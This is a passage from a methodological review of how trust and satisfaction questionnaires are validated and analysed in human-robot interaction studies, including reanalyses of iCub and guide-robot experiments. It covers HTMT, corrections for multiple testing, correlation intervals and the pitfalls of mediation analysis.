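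|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | .95 | .90 | .71 | Fails |
| Decision support | .93 | .86 | .74 | Fails |
| Persuasiveness | .88 | .77 | .59 | Fails |
| Cognitive load | .35 | .12 | .75 | Passes |

The researchers also calculated the heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT), which compares correlations between items from different scales with correlations between items from the same scale. The ratio for satisfaction and trust was .95, above the usual limit of .85 or .90.

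The correlation of .95 is an estimate with random measurement error removed. With alphas of .86 and .83, the two scales' ordinary scores would correlate at about .80. The guide-robot study found a correlation of .949 between ordinary scores, so its two scales overlapped even more than this pair, which clearly failed the check.

The satisfaction items were about being more satisfied and having one's expectations met, while the trust items were about trusting the system's decision and believing it was right, so similar wording is not the main reason for this failure. But the trust items asked whether *the explanation* had increased people's trust, and someone who found an explanation confusing is unlikely to say that it had. A question about how far people trust the system, with no mention of the explanation, would be better. Each scale also had only two items, and *AI-Automation Tooling in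 Computer Engineering Education* (2026) warns that two-item scales can inflate correlations between scales.

Cognitive load, or how much effort an explanation took to understand, was the only scale clearly distinct from the others. It was also the only scale on which choosing an explanation meant rating it worse. Anyone who chose the same explanation on every item without reading closely would have lowered the correlation between cognitive load and the other scales, and raised the correlations among those other scales. Cognitive load may therefore be less distinct than it looks.

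The researchers attributed the overlap to halo effects. They kept all six scales because these were reliable and theoretically distinct, but warned that any differences between them were provisional. The warning is sensible, but the scales' reliability doesn't show that they measure different things. The study reports that written reasons did better than highlighted words on all six measures. It would be safer to count this as about two findings, that people generally preferred the written reasons and that they found them less effort to understand.

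### When scales pass

Other studies have had better results. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an AI assistant, ratings of the assistant's ability, integrity, benevolence and human-likeness passed both tests. The highest correlation was .67, between ability and integrity. People can evidently distinguish between kinds of trust when the items are specific enough.

Some results fall near the limits. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) found an HTMT of .871 between trust in an AI translation system and how human-like people found it, which passes at .90 but fails at .85. A further test showed that the correlation was significantly below 1, but in a large enough sample even a correlation of .97 would pass that test. In *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026), trust and usefulness passed the Fornell–Larcker criterion but had an HTMT of .904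 (confidence interval .850 to .948). Reporting the HTMT and its interval makes more sense than arguing about whether it falls above or below a limit. *The Software Infrastructure Attitude Scale (SIAS)* (2025) quotes a definition that allows for this judgment, saying that the correlation, after correction for measurement error, should be low enough to regard the two measures as distinct.

An experiment can provide more direct evidence. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) asked 529 people to choose a coffee or a hotel from a set of recommendations. Their scales passed the Fornell–Larcker criterion. Adding sustainability information to the explanations raised ratings of how well they conveyed sustainability by 1.20 to 1.67 points on a 7-point scale, but raised clarity ratings by at most 0.11. If both scales had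 measured a general opinion of the explanations, the ratings should have risen by similar amounts. The study had no trust scale, so it doesn't show that satisfaction and trust can be separated in the same way.

Researchers could test this with two versions of a guide robot, one that explains itself clearly but takes a clumsy route and one that navigates well but mumbles its explanations. Trust in its navigation should fall more in the first version, and satisfaction with its explanations should fall more in the second. If both scores fell equally in both versions, the questionnaires would be measuring a general opinion of the robot.

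### Reducing the problem in a new study

The simplest precaution is to remove overlapping items before collecting data. If the satisfaction items are about the information the robot gives, the trust items should be about something else, such as whether the robot will avoid obstacles.

**Separating the measurements in time** also helps. Participants could rate the explanations straight after a walk and their trust in the robot the next day, when their mood has changed and they no longer remember their exact answers. But people who tend to give high ratings will still do so, some participants won't come back, and trust may have changed overnight.

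**Varying the format** makes it harder to repeat the same answer without thinking. *Beyond Adoption Intention* used different answer labels in different sections and separated items on different topics. The original Trust Perception Scale has a distinct format because people answer in percentages. Young and colleagues used five-point scales throughout, so they lost this advantage. Heron and Lau used a slider for the Trust Perception Scale and fixed answer options for another trust scale, though they suspected that the slider made answers less precise.

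Reversed items, for which agreement is unfavourable, help to reveal yes-saying. Halimeh and colleagues included "It was easy to make this choice" in a scale of how difficult the choice was, and it fitted well with the other two items. Researchers would have to write a reversed item for the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, such as "The explanation left out something I needed to know". Some people will misread reversed items, which adds random error, so they are worth trying out first.

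**Comparing ratings from the same person** removes stable rating habits. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), 116 people rated their trust in both a university chatbot and ChatGPT. If someone rates everything a point too high, subtracting one rating from the other removes the extra point. Each person in Young and colleagues' study took six walks, so the researchers could similarly check whether a person's trust rose most on the walks where their satisfaction rose most. Mood and halo effects from a particular walk would remain, but a strong correlation between these changes would be better evidence than the .949 correlation.

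A joint factor analysis needs far more than 12 or 21 people, so small studies should choose scales that a larger study has already tested together. They should also report both alphas so that readers can work out the ceiling on the correlation between the scales. If two scales are nearly indistinguishable, researchers can combine them into one score for general opinion of the robot, or keep the scale that matters more and measure the other judgment through behaviour, such as whether people let the robot lead them down a second corridor.

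## Computing and reading the correlations

Correlations between questionnaires can mislead if the sample is small or the researchers run many tests, even when the questionnaires measure different things. Both problems affect the 21-person iCub study by Bečková and colleagues. Their preprint reports four significant correlations between viewers' ratings of the explanations and their perceptions of the robot. The calculations below are a reanalysis that does not appear in the preprint and uses little more than the four coefficients and the number of viewers.

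| Rating of the explanations | Perception of the robot | Correlation | p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the face | Perceived experience | .449 | .041 | .02 to .74 |
| Satisfaction with the face | Likeability | .588 | .005 | .21 to .81 |
| Usefulness of one screen display | Affective trust | .456 | .038 | .03 to .74 |
| Intrusiveness of the other display | Affective trust | .634 | .002 | .28 to .84 |

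The p-values come from the usual formula, t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation and n is the number of people. For a correlation of .634 among 21 people, t is 3.57, which gives the corrected p of .002 in the table. The preprint's p-values for the two correlations with satisfaction are right.

### Counting the tests

The study correlated three ratings of each of the four channels with six perceptions of the robot, which makes 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 correlations. If none of the ratings were related to any of the perceptions, about 3.6 of the 72 (5%) would still be expected to have a p-value below .05. The study found four such correlations. If the 72 tests were independent, the probability of at least four significant results by chance alone would be about 49%.

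The count is only slightly more favourable for satisfaction alone. The study found two significant results in 24 tests. Chance alone would produce 1.2 on average, and would produce two or more about a third of the time.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 24 tests the threshold becomes .05/24, or about .002, and neither correlation with satisfaction meets it. For all 72 tests it is about .0007, and the correlation of .634 is no longer significant either. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, describe a brain-scanning study that detected activity in a dead salmon when no correction was applied.

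The right number of tests to correct for depends on what the researchers predicted in advance. If the iCub team had predicted that only satisfaction with the face would matter, there would have been six tests and a threshold of .008, which the correlation with likeability would have met. If they had predicted only that correlation, it would have needed no correction. But they described the study as a pilot and compared all the measures with each other, so 24 is the fairest number for satisfaction.

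These counts are approximate because the tests are not independent. Viewers who were satisfied with the face also tended to find it useful, so if satisfaction happens to correlate with likeability by chance, usefulness probably will too. The average number of false positives is still 3.6, but they tend to occur together, so one study might have none and another might have nine. This makes four significant results even less remarkable than they look, but it also makes the Bonferroni correction somewhat stricter than necessary.

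A correlation that fails the correction may still be real. The correlation with likeability has the stronger evidence of the two, since the smallest p-value from 24 independent tests would be .005 or lower only about 11% of the time if there were no real correlations. It would be reasonable to test it again in a second study.

### Calculating the intervals

The intervals in the table come from the statistician Ronald Fisher's method. Correlations can't go above 1, so the uncertainty around a high correlation extends further below it than above. Fisher's method converts the correlation to a scale without this limit, calculates the interval there, and converts the ends back to correlations.

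For likeability, the steps are:

1. Convert the correlation: z = ½ ln[(1 + .588) / (1 − .588)] = .675.
2. Find the standard error, which depends only on the number of people: 1/√(21 − 3) = .236.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives .213 and 1.137.
4. Convert these back to correlations: .21 and .81.

The study is compatible with a true correlation of .21 and with one of .81. At .21, satisfaction with the face would predict very little about how much someone likes the robot, while at .81 the two questionnaires would be close to measuring the same thing.

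Fisher developed the method for ordinary correlations, and rank correlations like those in the preprint are a little less certain. A common adjustment widens the intervals to about .17 to .83 for likeability and .00 to .75 for perceived experience, so whether the interval for perceived experience excludes zero depends on the formula.

### Why significant correlations are too large

With 21 people, a correlation has to be above about .43 (or below −.43) to be significant. If the true correlation were .30, a respectable result for two different questionnaires, a study of this size could reach significance only by overestimating it. About 26% of such studies would do so, and their estimates would average about .54. The other 74% would not reach significance, and readers might never hear of them.

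Makin and Orban de Xivry found the same pattern in simulations where the true correlation was zero. The false-positive correlations were between about .5 and .75 with 15 people, and .2 to .25 with 100. Small studies can only produce significant correlations that are large, so the size of such a correlation shouldn't make it more convincing.

The second iCub study shows how much these correlations can vary between samples. Among the first 21 viewers, the correlation between how useful and how intrusive they found the face was −.644 (p = .002). Among the 60 later viewers, it was −.262 (p = .043). The two groups were different, and a gap this large could also arise by chance (p = .07). Not every correlation shrank. For the face, the correlation between satisfaction and usefulness rose from .611 to .770. Still, a study planned around −.644 would have recruited far too few people to detect a correlation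 of −.262 reliably.

The sample a study needs depends on what it is for:

| Aim | People needed |
|---|---|
| An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .30 | 85 |
| The same, with a correction for 24 tests | About 165 |
| A stable estimate of its size | About 250 |

The first figure is a minimum for detecting that a relation exists. If a study of 85 people finds a correlation of .30, the 95% confidence interval still runs from .09 to .48. With 60 people, the chance of detecting a true correlation of .30 is about 65%.

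The last figure comes from simulations in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013). They counted an estimate as stable once it stayed within a chosen band around the true value as more people joined the sample. In typical scenarios this took close to 250 people. A misplaced parenthesis in the original program changed how it measured the band's width, according to *corEvol*, the repository that holds the corrected code. For a correlation of .30 the two measures differ by only about 10%, so 250 remains a sensible target.

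### Is the face really different from the other channels?

Bečková and colleagues gave the face special importance because it was the only channel where satisfaction correlated significantly with perceptions of the robot. This reasoning is very common but invalid, because one correlation can be significant and another nonsignificant even when the two hardly differ.

The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares two p-values that most researchers would treat as very different, .005 and .2. The first result lies 2.81 standard errors from zero and the second 1.28, so they are only 1.53 standard errors apart. If they come from two separate studies, the standard error of their difference is larger, so the difference is only about 1.08 standard errors, a size that commonly arises by chance.

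This is almost exactly the situation in the iCub study. The correlation between likeability and satisfaction with the face has a p-value of .005. The preprint does not report the corresponding correlation for speech, but any value between −.43 and .43 would be non-significant. A correlation of .30, for example, would have a p-value of .19.

Testing the difference takes a little more work here because the same 21 people gave all the ratings. Someone who was satisfied with the face was probably also fairly satisfied with the speech, so the two correlations tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample. The test therefore needs a third correlation, between the two satisfaction ratings. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, compared ten tests for this purpose in simulations and found five of them dependable, with a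 preference for the Williams test:

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[(n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / (2R(n − 1)/(n − 3) + m²(1 − r₁₂)³)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two correlations with likeability, m is their average and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two satisfaction ratings. R is 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂. The result follows a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom.

Suppose the correlation is .588 for the face and .30 for speech, and the two satisfaction ratings correlate at .50. Then R is .491, t is 1.49 and the p-value is .15, so the difference between the face and speech is not significant. The .30 and .50 are assumptions, because the preprint doesn't report either figure. The next table shows the p-value for this difference under several values of each.

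| Correlation of likeability with satisfaction with speech | Satisfaction ratings correlate at .3 | At .5 | At .7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .22 | .15 | .06 |
| .15 | .07 | .03 | .004 |
| .00 | .02 | .003 | <.001 |

The face does look different from speech if satisfaction with speech was uncorrelated with liking the robot in this sample, but it may not if the correlation was merely too small to be significant. Readers can't tell which is true, though one more table in the preprint would have shown them. Even the lower rows probably overstate the difference a little, because .588 is the largest of 24 correlations and so is likely to be an overestimate.

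The evidence is weaker for perceived experience, where the correlation of .449 does not differ significantly from .30 under any of the three assumptions in the table's columns.

Both significant correlations with satisfaction involve the face, but this is weak evidence that the face is special. If two false positives fell at random among the 24 tests, they would land in the same channel about one time in five. The real chance is higher, because people who like a robot probably also tend to credit it with more feeling. One would also expect two significant results, on average, if all 24 true correlations were about .13. Satisfaction would then be weakly related to everything tested, and the face would not be special.

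García‐Pérez gives a real example from a study of 73 students on a programming course. The ratio of two finger lengths on the right hand correlated significantly with their grades (−.22), while the ratio on the left hand did not (−.13). But the two correlations did not differ significantly from each other (Williams test, p = .46), so they don't show that grades are more closely related to the right hand's ratio than to the left's.

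*cocor*, a free package for the statistics program R, compares correlations from the same people or from different people, and it can use published coefficients when the raw data are not available. Comparing two correlations requires a larger sample than testing one. If the satisfaction ratings correlate at .50, a study would need about 170 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between correlations of .40 and .20.

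### Spearman or Pearson

Pearson's correlation, the most common kind, measures how closely the points on a graph follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the scores. The invented example below shows why the difference matters.

| Viewer | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| Likeability | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

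Among the first five viewers there is almost no relation, with Pearson's and Spearman's correlations both at −.10. Viewer F gives the top rating throughout. Including F raises Pearson's correlation to .89 and Spearman's to .37. F may be sincere, so there is no good reason to delete F's answers, but a conclusion about six people shouldn't depend on one of them.

Spearman's correlation was therefore a sensible choice for the iCub study, which had a small sample and 7-point scales. It doesn't fully protect against extreme answers, as the rise from −.10 to .37 shows. It also works less well when many people have the same score, as they often do for perceived experience. Scores averaged over several items have fewer ties, and the two coefficients are usually close when there are no extreme answers.

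Researchers designed the tests for comparing correlations with Pearson's correlation in mind. García‐Pérez found that even the dependable tests can give inaccurate results when the data are far from a normal distribution, and that it is hard to know in advance whether this will happen with a particular data set. The p-values in the table for face and speech are therefore rough. A study with a few hundred people could avoid the formulas by resampling its own data. A computer would draw thousands of new samples from the participants, calculate both correlations each time and record how much the difference between them varies.

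### Pooling researchers and lay users

Ten of the 21 viewers worked in human-robot interaction and 11 did not. Makin and Orban de Xivry show how mixing two groups can create a correlation. They simulated 20 people with two unrelated scores, split them into groups of ten and moved the groups apart on both scores. The correlation across all 20 grew as the groups separated, though nothing had changed within either group.

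If lay users in the iCub sample scored one standard deviation higher than researchers on both satisfaction and likeability, and the two scores were unrelated within each group, the correlation across all 21 participants would be about .20. For group differences alone to produce the correlation of .588, the groups would have to differ by about 2.4 standard deviations on both scores; for .449, by about 1.8. Differences that large seem unlikely, so pooling the two groups alone probably doesn't explain the correlations with the face, but it could easily have raised a modest correlation above the threshold of .43.

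Pooling the groups could also hide a real correlation if researchers were less satisfied with the explanations but liked the robot more.

In a study this small, it is better to subtract each group's average from its members' scores and correlate what is left than to split the sample. Subtracting the averages removes the difference between the groups and keeps everyone in the analysis, whereas a correlation among only ten people has to reach .63 to be significant. A scatterplot with the two groups in different colours would also let readers see whether the correlation comes from the difference between the groups.

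### Across people and within a person

A correlation across people shows whether those who are more satisfied with the robot's explanations also like the robot more. A designer usually wants to know whether the same person would like the robot more when its explanations were more satisfying, and the answers to these two questions can be completely different.

In this invented example, three people each take three walks with a guide robot and rate it after every walk. The robot explains more on difficult routes.

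| | Easy route | Medium route | Difficult route | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana: satisfaction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Dana: trust | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Eli: satisfaction | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Eli: trust | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Fay: satisfaction | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Fay: trust | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Across people, the correlation between average satisfaction and average trust is 1. Fay is the most satisfied and the most trusting, perhaps because she rates everything generously. Within each person, the correlation is −1. Everyone likes the fuller explanations on the difficult route but trusts the robot less there, presumably because the walk is more alarming. Pooling all nine pairs of ratings gives a correlation of 0, which describes neither pattern.

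Each viewer rated iCub only once, so the correlations reflect only differences between viewers. They can't show how a particular viewer's liking for iCub would change if it explained itself better.

When people give repeated ratings, mixing the two kinds of correlation can also make it too easy for a result to count as significant. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a study that measures ten people twice. If the researchers treat the results as coming from 20 people, a correlation needs to reach only .44 to be significant, instead of .63. The guide-robot study had 12 people who each took six walks. Counting the 72 walks as 72 people would lower the threshold from .58 to .23. A mixed-effects model avoids this by allowing for several ratings from the same person. A simpler method is to correlate each person's averages when comparing people, and to subtract those averages from the person's individual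 ratings before correlating them when comparing ratings within a person. The significance test should still account for the ratings coming from only 12 people.

### What to preregister and report

Preregistration means publishing the plan of a study before collecting the data. It would help here mainly by fixing the number of tests. A good plan for a follow-up to the iCub study would name one main correlation, such as the one between likeability and satisfaction with the robot's explanations as a whole, and label every other analysis exploratory. If the researchers want to claim that the face matters more than speech, the plan should include a test of that difference and a sample large enough to detect it.

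The plan should also settle the choices that are easy to adjust later: whether to use Spearman or Pearson correlations, how to correct for multiple tests, whether to recruit experts, and whose answers to exclude. Makin and Orban de Xivry note that researchers can preregister after a first exploratory study, before trying to repeat its result. This approach would suit the iCub findings.

Exclusions need particular care because they can change the size of an effect. In five of the 29 sessions in the pilot by Heron and Lau, speech recognition was so poor that the robot could hardly hold a conversation. The researchers had set a criterion for such sessions and left them out of the main analysis. They also published the results with everyone included, which few small studies do, so readers can choose which result to use. On a 100-point trust scale, the more responsive robot scored about 15 points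 higher without the five sessions (95% interval 7 to 22) and about 7 points higher with them (−2 to 17). The researchers warned that the exclusions might have inflated the effect, because the robot's behaviour may have influenced how well communication went.

A paper that reports correlations should include:

- every correlation the researchers calculated, including the nonsignificant ones, with its interval and the number of people behind it. A full table for the iCub study would have had 72 entries and fitted on one page;
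- the correlations between the satisfaction ratings for different channels, so that others can test whether the channels differ;
- a scatterplot for each main result, with different symbols for different groups;
- the anonymised data. With 21 rows, anyone could check in a few minutes whether the correlation with likeability survives without its most enthusiastic viewer.

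## Using mediation analysis to explain a correlation

Even a precise correlation from a large sample doesn't show why two ratings go together. Researchers often look for the reason using mediation analysis, a statistical model that divides the association between two variables into a direct part and parts that run through other variables. Bečková and colleagues used it in the 60-person iCub study. Their model assumes a causal order and doesn't test it, though readers may think it does. The analysis also seems to have counted each viewer three times.

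### Rival causal stories

Suppose that viewers who are more satisfied with a robot's explanations also like it more. At least three stories fit this correlation.

| Story | How it might happen | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations make the robot likeable | A viewer learns why iCub turned away and finds it considerate | Better explanations will raise liking |
| Liking makes explanations seem better | A viewer whom iCub has charmed forgives a vague explanation | A more appealing robot will get higher satisfaction ratings for the same explanations |
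| Something else drives both | A viewer who loves robots rates everything highly | Better explanations alone will not change liking |

All three can be true at once, but only the first gives a designer a reason to improve the explanations in order to make the robot more likeable.

Viewers' reactions to the robot's expressive face may also help explain the correlation. Every viewer saw the same face, so the face itself can't explain why some gave higher ratings than others, but differences in how they reacted to its happy mouth can.

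Researchers can deal with a general attitude to robots fairly easily by asking about it before the video and adjusting for it. A reaction to the robot's face is harder to deal with, because the face also helps convey the explanation. The reaction could be a confounder (a common cause of both ratings) or a mediator (a step by which the explanation makes people like the robot). Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, point out that researchers generally can't distinguish these roles statistically. They have to decide on a variable's role from what they know about the subject, before they run the analysis.

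### The path equations

The simplest mediation model has a predictor X, a mediator M and an outcome Y. The manual for jAMM, the software module that the iCub team used, gives two equations, which leave out constants and random error:

M = aX

Y = bM + cX

Here a is the difference in the mediator that goes with one extra point on the predictor. The coefficient b is the difference in the outcome that goes with one extra point on the mediator, among people with the same score on the predictor. The coefficient c is the direct effect. Putting the first equation into the second gives:

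Y = (ab + c)X

The total effect is therefore the indirect effect, ab, plus the direct effect, c. Suppose viewers who find the explanations one point more useful rate the robot 0.5 points more competent, and each point of competence goes with 0.4 points more trust. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the direct effect is 0.1, the total is 0.3, and the indirect effect through competence accounts for two-thirds of the association. With several mediators, the total effect is the direct effect plus the product ab for each mediator.

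Mediation analysis owes much of its popularity to a paper by Baron and Kenny, which had almost 125,000 citations by the time Schuler and colleagues wrote. The arithmetic works for any three variables in any order, but its results can be called "effects" only if each arrow in the model represents a causal relationship and the model includes every common cause of the variables it connects.

### The 60-person study

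Bečková and colleagues recruited 60 lay users, about three-quarters of them women, through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. As in the 21-person study, participants watched a video of iCub and then filled in 7-point scales. This time they rated three explanation modalities, and everything on the screen counted as one of them.

| Mean rating (1 to 7) | Satisfaction | Usefulness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
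| Verbal | 5.26 | 5.04 | 2.80 |
| Embodied | 4.30 | 4.38 | 2.63 |
| Graphical | 5.03 | 4.74 | 3.28 |

The face was again the least satisfying channel, although its mean was now above the midpoint of the scale. Viewers were significantly less satisfied with it than with the speech or the screen, and found it significantly less useful than the speech. The screen was more intrusive than the face. Its images sometimes flickered in the video because the robot's network was overloaded, which may have lowered the screen's ratings.

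When the team analysed men and women separately, the differences between modalities were significant only among women. The team acknowledges that this is weak evidence of a gender difference because the sample included so few men. Nobody mentioned the heat map of the speaker's face in the open comments, perhaps because it was hard to interpret.

The team then ran two mediation analyses, one for affective trust and one for cognitive trust. The predictor was the perceived usefulness of the explanations, not satisfaction with them. The mediators were ratings of the robot's competence, warmth, agency, likeability and experience. Usefulness and satisfaction ratings are related, but the study doesn't report how satisfaction correlates with perceived experience or likeability, so it doesn't directly retest the correlations from the 21-person study.

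### From usefulness to trust

Viewers who rated the explanations one point more useful scored .42 points higher on affective trust. The table shows how the model divides this association, with an asterisk marking each part that the team reported as significant.

| Path to affective trust | Usefulness to quality (a) | Quality to trust (b) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through competence | .48 | .32 | .15* |
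| Through warmth | .61 | .14 | .09* |
| Through agency | .49 | .14 | .07* |
| Through likeability | .38 | .08 | .03 |
| Through experience | .19 | −.09 | −.02 |
| Direct | | | .10* |
| Total | | | .42* |

Perceived experience and likeability both rose with usefulness, but neither significantly mediated the association between usefulness and affective trust. Neither significantly predicted trust after controlling for the other ratings. For likeability, this may be because it overlaps with warmth.

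Each additional point of usefulness went with a rise in likeability of .48 points for speech, .33 for the face and .32 for the screen. In the 21-person study, by contrast, likeability was significantly linked to satisfaction only for the face. For perceived experience, again only the face had a significant result (.24), but the figures for speech (.18) and the screen (.14) were not much lower, and the differences are well within their margins of error. Neither the likeability figures nor the experience figures suggest that the face plays a special role.

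For the face (the embodied modality), the path from perceived experience to affective trust was negative (−.13, p = .03), which looks more surprising. Among viewers who gave the same ratings on everything else in the model, those who credited iCub with more feeling trusted it slightly less. Some people may be unsettled by a robot that seems to have feelings. However, viewers apparently rated iCub's capacity to feel and their trust in it only once each, so the analysis used the same pairs of ratings for all three modalities. The path was −.07 for speech and −.08 for the screen. The differences between modalities can come only from how the model adjusts for the usefulness ratings, so they don't show that an expressive face makes perceived experience reduce trust.

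Bečková and colleagues also found that the direct effect on affective trust was close to zero for speech (.02) but significant for the face (.15) and the screen (.13). They suggest that spoken explanations build trust mainly by changing how people see the robot. That is possible, but they did not report a test of the difference between these effects, and the 95% intervals for speech (−.14 to .19) and the face (.03 to .26) overlap considerably.

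The results for cognitive trust are odd. Of the total effect of .31, .20 was direct and .10 ran through warmth. Competence contributed only .03 (p = .45), although cognitive trust is supposed to rest on judgments of competence. Yet competence was the largest contributor to affective trust, which is supposed to rest on feeling. Perhaps the scales did not separate the two kinds of trust well, or perhaps the overlap among the five ratings made it hard to estimate each one's contribution.

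The software's default model also treats the mediators as parallel, so that none affects another. If viewers think a robot is competent partly because it seems able to plan and remember, some of the effect through competence passes through agency first. Schuler and colleagues note that even two mediators in sequence create three indirect paths: one through each alone and one through both.

### Reversed arrows and missing causes

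An invented example shows how easily the method can find mediation where there is none. Suppose that people's general attitude to robots correlates at .70 with their ratings of usefulness, likeability and trust, and that none of these three affects another. Each pair of ratings will then correlate at .49 (.70 × .70). A mediation analysis with usefulness as the predictor and likeability as the mediator gives:

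- usefulness to likeability (a): .49
- likeability to trust (b): .33
- indirect effect: .49 × .33 = .16, a third of the total of .49

In a sample of 60 people with these correlations, the indirect effect would be significant (p = .03). A researcher might conclude that useful explanations make people like the robot, which makes them trust it, when the ratings are correlated only because robot enthusiasts give higher ratings on all three scales.

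Reversing the arrows doesn't reveal the mistake, because the indirect effect through likeability is still .16 when trust is the predictor and usefulness the outcome. In real data the indirect effects usually differ in size, and researchers sometimes prefer the order with the largest one. This is also a mistake, because when a model connects all three variables, every order of the arrows reproduces the observed correlations perfectly, so the data give no reason to prefer one order over another.

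The iCub viewers gave all their ratings after the video, so the timing doesn't show which opinion formed first. A viewer could have decided in the first scene that iCub was competent, and then judged its explanations more kindly. *Uncovering psychological mechanisms mediating the effects of drugs* describes the same problem in research on psychedelics, where a positive mood might lead people to feel more connected to others, rather than the connection improving their mood.

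Ratings from one sitting are a problem even if the researchers have the causal order right, because causes take time to work. Maxwell and Cole (2007), in *Bias in Cross-Sectional Analyses of Longitudinal Mediation*, showed that analyses of data from a single time point typically give substantially biased estimates, even when the whole effect passes through the mediator. This bias may matter in practice. *Mediators of the Pain–Depression Relationship in Adults with Chronic Pain*, a 2026 review, found that 27 of 34 studies used data from a single time point, and that several of the mediators those studies supported were not consistently supported in studies that followed people over time.

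An experiment solves only part of the problem. The methods blog Data Colada gives the example of a school that assigns some pupils to take quizzes, which make them study more. Pupils who love maths also study more, and they would get better grades anyway, so a mediation analysis overestimates how much each hour of study helps. It then underestimates the direct effect of the quizzes, because the direct and indirect effects must add up to the total. In one simulation on the blog, a variable that mediated nothing appeared to mediate 100% of the effect.

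*Description, prediction and causation* uses the term "mediation paradox" for the fact that randomly assigning people to a treatment doesn't randomly assign them to a level of the mediator. If researchers gave better explanations to a random half of iCub's viewers, who found the robot competent still wouldn't be random. People who already liked robots would be more likely to rate it as both competent and trustworthy.

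Even with better software, researchers still need to measure common causes of the mediator and the outcome. In the simulations in *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables*, every method gave biased estimates of indirect effects when it left these causes out. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* examined 50 mediation studies in health research and found that 72% did not clearly report what they did about them.

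### Sixty people or 180 rows

Another problem with the iCub analysis is that each viewer rated the usefulness of three modalities but apparently rated the robot only once. If the researchers put each modality on its own row, their data had 180 rows and included each viewer's trust rating three times. Software that treats the rows as independent would analyze the data as if 180 people had taken part.

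Bečková and colleagues don't state how many rows they used, but their results strongly suggest 180. For affective trust, they report a standardized total effect of .59 with a test statistic of 8.87. Testing a correlation of that size for significance gives a statistic of 9.7 for 180 independent rows and only 5.6 for 60 people.

The standard errors also fit this. Dividing each modality's total effect by its test statistic gives standard errors of about .100 for speech, .073 for the face and .071 for the screen. If these estimates came from three separate groups of people, their average would have a standard error of .048, close to the .047 calculated for the reported average. But all three estimates came from the same 60 people with the same trust ratings, so the real uncertainty must be larger.

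The team used a mixed-effects model to compare satisfaction across modalities, which avoided this problem. The jAMM manual describes no such option for mediation. In a forum thread called *jAMM GLM Mediation Model*, a user asked how to analyse people's ratings of three policies, and the module's author advised entering them as three separate variables. For iCub, that would mean one row per viewer, with the three usefulness ratings in separate columns.

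Without the raw data, we can only put a rough bound on the damage. If the three rows from each person contained no more information than one, the standard errors would be too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Dividing the test statistics by this number gives the harshest reasonable correction:

| Part of the association with affective trust | Reported statistic | Divided by √3 | New p-value |
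|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 8.87 | 5.12 | <.001 |
| Through competence | 3.66 | 2.11 | .03 |
| Through agency | 2.42 | 1.40 | .16 |
| Through warmth | 2.28 | 1.32 | .19 |
| Direct | 2.18 | 1.26 | .21 |

The overall association between usefulness and affective trust remains clearly significant. The path through competence is only just significant, and the paths through agency and warmth no longer are.

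The correction is somewhat too large for the paths from usefulness to the robot's qualities, because the usefulness ratings differed between modalities. It is about right for the paths from the qualities to trust, where the rows repeat the same numbers. Correcting only the paths to trust gives 2.23 for competence, 1.45 for agency and 1.34 for warmth, so the conclusions stay the same.

The negative path from experience to trust for the face is doubtful for the same reason. Its standard error is about .06, the same as for the average of the three modalities, which suggests that the software used all 180 rows for both. The correction raises the path's p-value from .03 to about .22.

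### Mediation analysis as a source of hypotheses

Mediation analysis is still useful because researchers who draw the arrows have to state what they think causes what, and readers can then object to a particular arrow. *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025) makes a similar argument, though it calls the necessary assumptions "extremely strong" and warns that they might be implausible in every situation.

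The iCub results suggest a hypothesis worth testing, which is that useful explanations make a robot seem competent and that people feel more comfortable with a robot that seems competent. They also suggest that making a robot more likeable, or seem more able to feel, may do little to increase affective trust if nothing else changes. Both ideas could easily be wrong, but they are more specific than the idea that explanations build trust.

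*Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026), an experiment on how visual framing affects how people see congresswomen, is a good model for reporting mediation results. Its analysis plan labelled the mediation analysis exploratory because randomizing what people saw did not randomize the mediators. It also reported a sensitivity analysis of how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to remove the indirect effect.

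*The Attention-Directing Ability of Teams* (2026) explains how this works. It assumes that an unmeasured cause makes the errors in the two equations correlate, and recalculates the indirect effect for different strengths of that correlation. In the invented example above, the indirect effect disappears at a correlation of .33. A common cause would produce this correlation if it explained a third of the remaining variation in both likeability and trust. General attitude to robots does so in the example, and could plausibly do so in a real study. If the effect disappeared only at .80, an unmeasured cause would be a much less convincing explanation.

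### Designs that could support a causal reading

The easiest improvement is to measure the variables in their assumed causal order. Viewers could state their attitude to robots before the video, then rate the explanations after the first scene, the robot's competence after the second and their trust after the third. The researchers should also ask about trust and competence at the start, because someone who trusted the robot from the beginning could rate everything highly at each stage. This design makes reverse causation less plausible, but it doesn't rule out unmeasured common causes.

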